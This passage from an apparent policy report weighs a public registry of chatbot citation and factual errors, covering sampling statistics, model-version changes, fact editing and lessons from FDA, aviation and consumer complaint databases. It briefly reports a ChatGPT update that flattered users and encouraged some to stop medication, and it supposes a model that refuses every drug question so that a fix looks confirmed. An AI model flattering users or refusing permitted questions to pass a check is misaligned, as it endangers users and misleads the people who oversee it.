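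More importantly, hardly anyone could use a registry with one entry per false claim. Many entries would describe an answer that only one person saw. Staff would also have to decide whether two differently worded false answers were the same error. A reader who searched for a claim and didn't find it would learn nothing, because the registry would hold only a tiny part of all the false claims.

User reports would also be a biased sample. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People who never open a source won't notice that it doesn't support the answer, so a registry that relied on users would probably receive too few reports of attribution failures. Auditors who check every citation could catch some of the failures that users miss.

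### Errors that could share an entry

Many errors fall into a few types. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 invented citations from papers accepted by a leading AI conference. In 66 the whole reference was made up, and in 27 some of the details were wrong. In the Stanford study, over 70 per cent of the wrong answers occurred because the chatbot either failed to find a relevant source or answered from a source about something similar.

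The audits suggest several classes of error that are common or serious enough to deserve an entry for each product that makes them.

| Class of error | Type of failure | Evidence | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | Attribution | About 147,000 in papers from 2025, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate | A catalogue search, and sometimes the publisher's confirmation |
| Real works with wrong authors or other details | Attribution | 27 of the 100 citations that Ansari sorted | The work's catalogue record |
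| Altered or invented quotations | Attribution | Significant problems in 12% of the answers with quotations in the EBU study | The original article or recording |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | Attribution, and often factual | 2.7% of the claims that Xu and colleagues checked | The page as it stood that day |
| Old facts presented as current | Factual | Among the most common accuracy problems in the EBU study | A dated source |
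| Acceptance of a false detail in the question | Factual | Accuracy as low as 19% in the study Stanford HAI describes | A fact check of the question |
| False accusations against a named person or company | Factual | Individual cases, such as the Munich publishers; no rate | Depends on the accusation |

Each entry would still have to be specific. The EBU's result for Gemini could have made a good one because it names the product and version, gives a failure rate, and refers to a set of questions that Google could run again. The free version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had missing or faulty sources in 72 per cent of 675 answers to questions about the news. Readers could have acted on this result, since two competing products had a rate of 15 per cent.

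None of these audits measures how often chatbots make false accusations, which may well be rare. A single false accusation could be enough for a registry entry, as with the worst outputs in Cattell and colleagues' design.

Error rates are generally a poor guide to harm. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 95 per cent of claims in the health category, the highest share of any category, while sport made up half of all searches. A registry that ranked its entries by number of errors could easily put sports results above drug interactions. The EBU's journalists judged whether an error could mislead a reader, but they could not know whether it had misled anyone or what that person did next. To set priorities, a registry would need information about what people use the answers for, which most audits don't collect.

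## Experiments on reproducing an error and confirming a fix

A developer that receives a report about the fake medical article will usually start by asking its chatbot the same question. In the invented case, the chatbot cited the article in 3 of 60 runs, so the first answer will probably omit it, and all of the first ten may well omit it too. The developer then has to work out whether the report was wrong, the error is rare, or the model has changed since the tester used it.

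### Why the same question gets different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the likeliest tokens. If z_i is the model's score for token i, the probability of picking that token at temperature T is:

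P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the fake article depends on a single choice between two tokens, and the token that starts the fake title has a 5 per cent chance at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which cuts that chance to about 0.3 per cent. At temperature zero, the model always picks the likelier token, so the error disappears. A developer who tested only at zero would miss an error that still reached one user in 20 at temperature 1. If the wrong token had a 60 per cent chance, the same test would produce the error every time. *GYROval* (2026) cites a similar warning by Miller that lowering the temperature can bias an estimate instead of making it more precise.

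Outside testers often can't choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set it, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores the setting.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

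Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured this effect and then removed it. The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

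This consistency slowed the system. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. *GYROval* puts the loss at roughly a third of a server's output. It also notes that companies selling access to hosted models don't currently guarantee identical answers.

An answer's wording can change without affecting whether it is true. For example, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct answers to where Richard Feynman was born. Similarly, *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, at temperature zero, wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of a program per experiment, and all of them worked.

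Batching probably has little effect on an error as rare as the fake article. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that batching matters most for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1. Models that reason at length before answering are more sensitive. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in these models, a small rounding difference early on can change the chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

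### Changes to the model and its surroundings

The developer may also have changed the model between the report and the check. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model identifier will always refer to the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But the company can change the software around the model, such as its safety filters, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour.

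OpenAI offers programmers fixed versions of many models, but its *chat latest* page lists no dated version of the model used in ChatGPT. If the company changes that model, someone who found an error in the old version may be unable to reproduce the error. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for dated versions of GPT-5's chat model so that published results would stay reproducible.

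In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for model changes that companies hadn't announced. Every hour, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programmers use hosted models. They recorded the probabilities of the first token in each reply and looked for lasting shifts. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected models with openly published weights, and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked. When they asked some of the providers about the changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

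The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and it works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for probabilities by finding prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. With these prompts, even a tiny change to the model alters how often each token appears in the replies. They monitored 53 cheap endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes in 8. One provider's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes was the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

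Web search also adds variation, because pages and rankings change. Xu and colleagues found live temperatures in Google's AI Overviews, but the temperatures had changed before the researchers could save the source. A chatbot may also use details from a person's earlier conversations or follow standing instructions such as "always give references", so two people who type the same question may give the model different inputs.

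| Source of variation | Who can control it | What a registry entry should record |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The developer, and users where the product offers the setting | Number of runs, and the temperature if known |
| Arithmetic that depends on batching | The developer, at a cost in speed | Dates and times of the runs |
| Updates to the model or server | The developer | Model version, and the date of each run |
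| Search results | Nobody fully, though the developer can save the pages the model read | Copies of those pages, or a note that search was off |
| Memory and settings | The user, by starting with a fresh account | Language, location, instructions and other settings |

If a developer controlled everything in the table, it could replay a single bad answer exactly. This would help engineers find the cause, but it wouldn't show how many users would see the error, since users' wording and settings vary.

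### A test of consistency

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance falls when a model has to be right every time. Their 544 questions are easy for people. One task, for example, is to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four slightly different versions of the same task. The researchers put every question to each of 18 models six times, with no web search or other tools.

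If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those six answers, drawn at random, are all correct is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 83 per cent on a single try but 5/15, or 33 per cent, on this measure. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

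The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Their scores on the stricter measure ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent and averaged 85.8 per cent.

These lower scores are still higher than they would be if errors occurred at random. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on single tries. With random errors, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70 per cent of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so in 92.4 per cent because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six tries, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Many errors are therefore much easier to reproduce than the fake article.

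Small changes to a question can greatly change how often models get it wrong. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions produced 11 wrong answers in total. A developer who rewords a reported question before testing it could easily miss the error.

Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.1 per cent on the strict measure with little reasoning and 80.5 per cent with a lot. A registry entry that left out the reasoning setting could therefore make the same model look much better or worse.

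These scores don't predict how often models get facts or citations wrong, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one model fail, and misread images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. But the same method, testing several versions of a question and running each several times, would work well for factual errors.

### How many runs it takes to reproduce an error

Three failures in 60 runs give an estimated failure rate of 5 per cent, but the true rate could be quite different. The standard 95 per cent interval runs from the rate at which three or more failures would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time to the rate at which three or fewer would. If p_L is the lower limit and p_U the upper one, they solve these equations:

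Σ (k = 3 to 60) C(60, k) p_L^k (1 − p_L)^(60 − k) = 0.025

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(60, k) p_U^k (1 − p_U)^(60 − k) = 0.025

The solutions are about 1 per cent and 14 per cent. The tester has shown that the error happens, but knows only roughly how often.

If the true rate of an error is p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, a developer needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) runs, rounded up.

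| True failure rate | Chance of seeing the error in 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 14% | 78% | 20 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

If an error appears in 5 per cent of answers, a developer who asks the question ten times will more likely than not miss it, and would be wrong to close the report as "could not reproduce". The last row shows why reports are much easier to check when a prompt injection has to work half the time, as OpenAI requires.

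The formulas assume that every run has the same chance of failing, which is doubtful when the runs use six different wordings. If all three failures came from one wording, that wording failed in 3 of 10 runs and the others in none of 50. The average of 5 per cent would then describe neither group well, and the developer should investigate the wording that failed. The entry should therefore give results for each wording separately.

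Testers can also mislead themselves by testing many topics. Suppose a model invents references in 1 per cent of answers on every medical topic, and someone tests 100 topics with 60 runs each. About two topics will show three or more failures by chance. If the tester reports only those two, the model will seem to invent references more often on them than on other topics. A fresh set of runs on the same topics would usually reveal the mistake, so registry maintainers should ask for one before marking an error as confirmed.

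A failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. A script can count how often one fake title appears, but after a fix the chatbot might stop citing that title and invent another. Counting every answer that cites any nonexistent article is more useful but takes more work. If each answer has ten references, 300 runs produce 3,000 references to look up. A pharmacist who received one bad answer can't do that, so the developer or the registry would have to.

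### How many clean runs it takes to confirm a fix

If a developer sees no failures in n runs after a fix, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That limit is about 5 per cent after 60 clean runs and about 1 per cent after 300, but no number of clean runs can prove that the rate is zero.

Sixty clean runs are therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. If the original failure rate was really 1 per cent, an unchanged model would have a 55 per cent chance of producing 60 clean runs. Comparing the two sets of runs directly gives a similar result. If the fix did nothing and there were three failures in 120 runs, the chance that all three would fall in the first 60 is C(60, 3) / C(120, 3), or 12 per cent. With 300 clean runs after the fix, that chance falls to 0.4 per cent, which is much more convincing.

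The retest should also include new wordings, because a developer might have fixed only the published ones. It should also check that the chatbot still answers. A model that refuses every question about drug interactions would produce no fake articles in 300 runs, but pharmacists still couldn't use it for those questions.

### Correcting one fact inside a model

A developer might try to correct a single false fact by changing the model's weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published a method for this called ROME. It finds the part of the network that contributes most to recalling a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and changes the weights there so that the model gives a different answer, such as Rome. They mostly inserted false facts, because a model that starts giving a false answer must have learned it from the edit.

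The first results, from an older model called GPT-2 XL, were encouraging. The edited fact became more probable than the original in about 96 per cent of reworded prompts. The edits did little damage to facts about similar subjects. The correct answer was more probable than the inserted one in 75 per cent of those tests, compared with 78 per cent before editing.

More realistic tests gave much worse results. In 2025, Wanli Yang and colleagues pointed out that earlier researchers had usually fed the model the correct words of the answer as it wrote, so one wrong word could not affect the rest. When the models had to write the whole answer themselves, the success rate of several editing methods fell from about 96 per cent to 38.5 per cent. The rate was far lower after 1,000 edits in a row. A year earlier, Yang and other colleagues had found that a single ROME edit could sometimes ruin a model's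 general abilities.

Editing one fact in a model also tends not to update the facts that follow from it. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with about 5,000 edits. For example, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also say that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods often failed to make such changes. The same year, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found that models could usually repeat an edited fact, such as the name of a new British prime minister, but did very badly on questions that depended on it, such as whom the prime minister is married to.

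An edit changes only one set of weights. If the developer trains the next model from scratch on text that contains the old error, that model can learn the error again. A registry entry marked "fixed" would then be wrong from the day of the new release.

Most of these experiments used open models much smaller than today's leading ones, so the exact success rates may not apply to current products. The fake article would probably be harder to correct this way than the location of a tower, because the model may be generating a plausible title rather than recalling a stored fact that an edit could overwrite. An edit that blocked one fake title would not stop it from generating others.

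### Fixes outside the model

Both 2023 studies found that corrections worked better when made outside the model's weights. Cohen and colleagues got their best results by putting the new fact in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues kept the edited facts in a separate store, which the model consulted as it worked through a question. Commercial chatbots do something similar when they retrieve web pages or documents before answering. The developer can correct a document in minutes, and the correction stays in place when a new model replaces the old one.

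Retrieval works only if the system finds the right document and the model follows it. Xu and colleagues found that 2.7 per cent of claims made by Google's system contradicted a page it had cited.

For the fake article, the developer could check every reference against a library catalogue before showing it to the user. This would also catch other invented articles, even ones that nobody has reported. But the check would need to be very accurate, because most references are real. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 references are fake, and that the check catches 49 of them but also wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the real ones. It would then block about 100 real references along with the 49 fakes. Showing a warning beside each doubtful reference may be better than removing it.

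A catalogue check would still let through real articles that don't support what the chatbot says about the two drugs. It would also protect only the product that uses it, so the registry might have to mark the error as fixed on ExampleChat's website but still open in a pharmacy app built on the same model.

### Keeping an entry up to date

These results suggest that a registry can work despite nondeterminism, but each entry should record the model version, the date, and how many runs produced the error. An entry that says only "ExampleChat cited a fake article" is hard to confirm or declare fixed. If it says "ExampleChat 4.1 cited nonexistent articles in 3 of 60 runs on 1 March", others can repeat the measurement for as long as that version is available. Such rates can be fairly stable even when individual answers vary. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*,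 three runs of GPT-5 on the same tasks each had a success rate close to 96 per cent, although the model didn't necessarily produce the same answers.

The history of the invented entry might then look like this.

| Date | Version | Tester | Failures / runs | Likely failure rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 4.1 | Outside tester | 3 / 60 | 1–14% | Unconfirmed |
| 20 March | 4.1 | Developer | 12 / 300 | 2–7% | Open |
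| 10 June | 4.2 | Developer | 0 / 300 | Below 1% | Fixed in 4.2 |
| 5 September | 5.0 | Registry | 9 / 300 | 1–6% | Reopened |

Retesting every entry every day would be expensive, but the registry could use a cheap change detector to decide when to retest. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that checking an endpoint every hour with their newer method would cost about 52 cents a year. The registry could repeat the 300 runs whenever the method detected a change, and also at fixed intervals in case it missed one. The method works best at the lowest temperature, so it may be less sensitive for models that ignore the temperature setting. It also monitors only endpoints for programmers, not chatbot websites. Developers could solve most of this problem by announcing every change that might affect answers and keeping old versions available to testers for a few months.

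Failure rates are less suitable for very rare but serious errors, such as a false accusation of murder. An outsider might never see such an answer again, even in thousands of runs, and a screenshot is easy to fake. The developer may still have the original conversation, so the registry's operators could ask it to confirm that the chatbot gave the answer. If the developer refused or had deleted the conversation, the entry could only describe an unconfirmed report.

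## What public databases of errors and complaints have achieved

Several organisations publish lists of AI failures, and US agencies have collected complaints about products, medicines and flights for decades. Some of the agencies' databases have led to safer products, usually because someone analysed many reports together. The AI lists have informed judges and researchers, but it is hard to find a developer that changed a product because of an entry.

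### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database was created to provide something like the accident records kept for aviation and roads, but for AI. People submit press articles and other public documents, and editors group them into numbered incidents. Its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page shows that the numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026. In Incident 1695, an AI tool that takes notes in medical appointments reportedly added to an Australian patient's record the false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

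The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Nineteen of them are in a group that covers fabricated citations, false quotations and other errors in formal records. That figure is only a rough count of factual and attribution failures, because the group includes a system that skipped graduates' names at a ceremony, and a different group contains a case of chatbots misidentifying a news photograph.

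Atherton, who edits the database, warns against using its clusters to measure how often harm occurs. Kosovo has a large cluster because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around its election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. An editor who searched as hard for invented medical references would probably find a cluster of those too.

The OECD monitor is much larger, with about 19,051 incidents and hazards in November 2026, because software collects them from news articles. Incidents have recently attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues argue in *Message Incoming* (2024) that databases built mainly from media reports probably capture a small fraction of all incidents, and are better suited to holding developers publicly accountable than to government analysis.

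Researchers at MIT use an AI model to rate the severity of each entry in the AI Incident Database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* cautions that the reports are voluntary and vary in quality, so any trends are only indicative. The ratings also leave out harm that builds up over many small events.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is closer in form to the CVE list. It lists weaknesses in AI systems as numbered entries and sorts them into security, ethics and performance. An entry can be based on a test result, so a factual error could qualify before it harmed anyone.

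None of these databases can make a developer reply. The AI Incident Database has a category for official responses, but the organisations involved decide whether to respond. Developers do react to press coverage, as Google and Microsoft did after the NPR test. If an editor later adds the same story to a database, the entry deserves little credit for the change.

### A list of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a list much closer to a registry of factual and attribution failures. It covers court decisions about invented material, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. Charlotin started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data there was on the problem. The list contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

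Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, with exceptions for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Judges have therefore done most of the checking, which helps explain how one person can maintain such a long list. The entry for the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation, seven misrepresented cases and a $5,000 penalty.

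The list is far less informative about the AI products. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that only 34 identified the tool. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 such entries a year later, and 117 of them named a tool. A judge deciding whether to punish a lawyer has little reason to find out which version of a chatbot the lawyer used or what the lawyer typed.

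The list has had some influence. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court cited the list's count of 239 American cases involving lawyers, Vaquill reports. Charlotin also used the database to develop a program that checks references. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the research services Westlaw and Lexis changed their warnings on decisions that mention invented citations. That is a product change, but publishers made it, and the decisions may have prompted it more than Charlotin's list did.

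It is harder to tell whether the list has made lawyers more careful. Vaquill counted 14 US entries involving lawyers in 2024 and 207 in 2025, so the publicity did not quickly stop the problem. Worldwide, Charlotin's count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools.

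Part of the fall may reflect delays in adding cases. The list grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the fourth-quarter count, so some must belong to earlier quarters. The latest figures will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Judges may also write less about invented citations as the problem becomes familiar. But if the fall continues after the late cases are added, it will be better evidence of improvement than anything in the incident databases, because the list's entry rule has stayed roughly the same.

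### The missing denominator

Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Judging that would require knowing how many court filings people prepared with AI, and nobody knows. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, attempts an estimate. It compares about 955 documented US cases of AI hallucination with roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and arrives at one in 41,000.

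This figure is too low to use as an error rate for AI, because it omits errors that nobody caught and its denominator includes cases in which nobody used AI. Suppose, for illustration, that people used AI in 5 per cent of the cases and that courts caught one problem in ten. The rate would then be about one in 200 AI-assisted cases. Both assumptions are guesses, and changing them could raise or lower the rate substantially.

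The same gap makes it impossible to rank products by the number of complaints. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 18 cases involved ChatGPT and 5 involved Claude. If lawyers used ChatGPT ten times as often as Claude, ChatGPT would have caused about a third as many cases per use as Claude. If they used the two equally, it would have caused more than three times as many.

Publicity also affects the count. After a news story about fake citations, more people check their citations and know where to report a bad one, so reports can rise while the error rate falls. A developer that makes reporting easy will receive more reports than one that hides the form. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a list of 289 cyberattacks in which attackers may have used AI, cautions that its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up.

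Failure rates from repeated tests don't have this problem, because the number of runs is known. The fake medical article, for example, appeared in 3 of 60 runs. A registry can therefore compare products on a shared test, but it should not rank them by number of complaints.

### A right of reply at SaferProducts.gov

SaferProducts.gov is a US government site where people report injuries and hazards from household products such as toys and heaters. The Consumer Product Safety Commission opened it in 2011, as a 2008 law required. A report must identify the product and its maker and describe the harm or risk. The person filing it must give contact details, which the site does not publish, and confirm that the report is true to the best of their knowledge.

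The Commission tries to send the report to the company within five business days and normally publishes it ten business days later. The company can have a comment published alongside it. If the company argues the report is materially inaccurate, the Commission can take five more days to consider the claim. The site carries a notice that the Commission does not guarantee the reports' accuracy.

The baby-carrier maker Ergobaby sued in 2011 to keep out a report that linked its product to an infant's death. A federal judge agreed that the report was misleading and barred its publication. The judge also let the company sue anonymously and sealed much of the case. Consumer groups challenged the secrecy, and in 2014 an appeals court ordered the lower court to unseal the records and reveal the company's name, but the ban on publishing the report remained.

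The case supports both sides of the argument about open complaint sites. A court concluded that the Commission had been about to publish something misleading about a named product, so the company was not simply trying to hide a fault. But the public learned of the dispute only after years of litigation. Publishing a reply would have cost much less than litigation, although a company accused of causing a death may reasonably think a reply isn't enough.

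There is little evidence on whether the site has prevented injuries. A 2013 review by the US Government Accountability Office concentrated on whether people knew about the site and found it useful.

### Unverified reports at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of harm from medicines and medical devices without first establishing that the product caused it. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, compares 11 reporting systems, including the FDA's. Drug manufacturers must report to the FDA, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. The FDA does not know how many people used each product without trouble, so it warns readers not to calculate rates from the reports.

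Unverified reports have nevertheless led to changes in many products. Lester and colleagues (2013) found that individual reports of this kind were the largest source of evidence for the safety changes the FDA made to drug labels in 2010. They accounted for 52 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for clinical trials.

The case of a vaccine against rotavirus, a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, shows how officials can use a small and incomplete set of reports. By July 1999, after doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, VAERS, the vaccine database that the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in vaccinated infants. The CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose, but only about 11 of the reported cases fell within that week.

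Although the vaccine looked safe on those numbers alone, officials knew that doctors report only some of the cases they see, so there could have been many more than 11. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine while it investigated. Further studies confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the product in October. The reports did not prove that the vaccine was dangerous, but the CDC learned from them what to study.

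A public database can also mislead people when the regulator allows some reports to be left out. Until 2019, the FDA let some device makers send certain reports to a database that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News found that for 2016, the public database had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one had nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. The FDA released the hidden records and, in 2021, tightened its rules for staplers used inside the body.

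Developers could easily repeat this mistake with an AI registry. If a developer published the errors outsiders reported but withheld those its own staff found, readers might take a short public list as a sign of a reliable model.

### Confidential reports from pilots

Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, but the space agency NASA collects the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database.

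Pilots who report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a licence suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. Because of these terms, the FAA hears about near misses that only the pilot may have noticed. If a pilot misreads an instruction and then corrects the mistake, there may be no damage to investigate, but a similar mistake could later cause a crash.

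NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System sends urgent warnings to people who can fix a hazard, such as a confusing chart. The system's effect on the number of crashes is hard to isolate because aircraft, training and other kinds of reporting improved over the same decades. The volume of reports is good evidence that confidentiality and limited immunity encourage people to come forward, but weaker evidence of how many lives the reports save.

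A pharmacist who almost relied on a fake article is in a similar position to the pilot. Reporting the article means admitting to a near mistake at work, so the pharmacist may prefer to say nothing. A registry could keep the pharmacist's name and workplace confidential while still naming the chatbot, whereas the aviation system normally leaves out the airline's name as well as the pilot's.

### Finding a pattern in separate complaints

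A single complaint about a chatbot may describe a one-off error. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose collecting complaints about one named system, analysing them together over time, and deciding in advance what result would trigger action. They argue that most AI databases only collect complaints. The AI Incident Database mixes events involving many systems, so its combined entries reveal little about any one system.

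One paper contrasts VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, so customers get answers. But the paper identifies no enforcement or new law that resulted from analysing the complaints together. This may understate the complaints' influence, because the bureau has long maintained that they help it decide which companies to examine. Outside researchers have also found troubling patterns in the same data, which suggests that anyone who analysed it could have found them.

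In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, in some cases encouraging people to stop taking medication. Users posted examples online, and their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts served as a rough count of complaints. But the problem affected almost everyone and made for funny posts, and OpenAI could solve it by restoring the previous version. A fake article on an obscure drug interaction would affect few people, wouldn't make a funny post, and couldn't be fixed by restoring an earlier version.

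In a related paper, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe a statistical test for such patterns. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If μ⁰ is the group's share of users and μ its share of reports, the test looks for groups in which:

μ > β × μ⁰

The analyst chooses β, which sets how over-represented a group has to be. At β = 2, a group that makes up 10 per cent of users would have to file more than 20 per cent of the reports.

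The test works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's true share of reports were β × μ⁰. After each report, the gambler's money M changes as follows:

new M = old M × (1 + λ(x − βμ⁰))

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the group is not over-represented, the gambler has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290. An analyst who watches 29 groups and raises an alarm at $290 therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of any false alarm, however often they check the results.

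The researchers used those settings on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran this test and two others on the reports in order of arrival. All three flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the value of β. The alarm would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021.

The researchers' task was easier because they already knew to select reports that mentioned myocarditis. An analyst without that hindsight would first have needed a reason to suspect it, which doctors' case studies might have supplied in early 2021.

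The test also depends on who chooses to report. If a group reports its harms up to b times as readily as the average user, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The analyst has to estimate b from other evidence because they cannot work it out from the reports alone.

A registry could compare topics instead of groups of people. Suppose that 2 per cent of questions to a hypothetical chatbot concern drug interactions, but 20 per cent of the reports of fake references do. With 20 topics, a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, β = 2 and λ = 1, the test would typically raise an alarm after about 60 reports, around 12 of them about drug interactions. The test would not require knowing the total number of fake references the chatbot had produced.

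However, someone would need to know the 2 per cent figure, and probably only the developer does. The alarm could also be misleading, because pharmacists may check references more carefully than people asking about films do. If pharmacists were ten times as likely to report a fake reference, the chatbot might be no worse on drug interactions than on other topics. The sensible response to an alarm is to run a few hundred test questions on that topic and count the failures.

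### Who should keep a registry, and on what terms

A developer has the best information for analysing complaints, while an outside organisation has to rely mainly on public pressure. When the Mozilla Foundation collected data from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching, YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether the findings had changed its recommendations.

Outside projects also run out of money. Dai, Raji and colleagues mention a defunct browser extension for checking delivery workers' pay. Croxton and colleagues estimated that a US government centre for AI incident reports would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. They wanted NIST to run it, partly because NIST does not punish companies, much as NASA does not punish pilots.

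The aviation system seems the best model for who should run the registry. An independent body with stable funding and no power to fine anyone would run it, and developers would supply the information only they have, such as version histories and the share of questions on each topic. Until such a body exists, a developer could run its own registry, but the stapler case is a reason to require developers to include the errors their staff find.

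The FDA's experience shows that unverified reports can be very useful to people who know how to analyse them. They are less suitable for a pharmacist who wants to know whether a particular article is real. As a compromise, a registry could grade the evidence for each entry, as *AI Hacking Incidents* does. It lists 146 attacks as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected.

Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of serious events, because vague rules fill a system with reports that nobody can use. A registry of factual errors might do better to start with one type of error, such as nonexistent references. A single nonexistent reference may do little harm, so a registry limited to serious events would miss most of them.

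Developers should have a right of reply, since they may know that a tester used an old version or that another company's software caused the error. SaferProducts.gov has a workable timetable, which gives companies a few days to respond and a short extension if they claim an entry is inaccurate. The registry's keeper publishes the entry if the developer doesn't reply. When the developer disputes it, the keeper can correct a demonstrable mistake and otherwise publish the objection next to the evidence.

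## How reporters and developers could game a registry

Reporters and developers both have a reason to manipulate a registry once its entries can earn reporters money or drive away developers' customers. People have already tried most of the likely tricks on bug bounties, AI leaderboards and complaint systems.

### Reports written for money or credit

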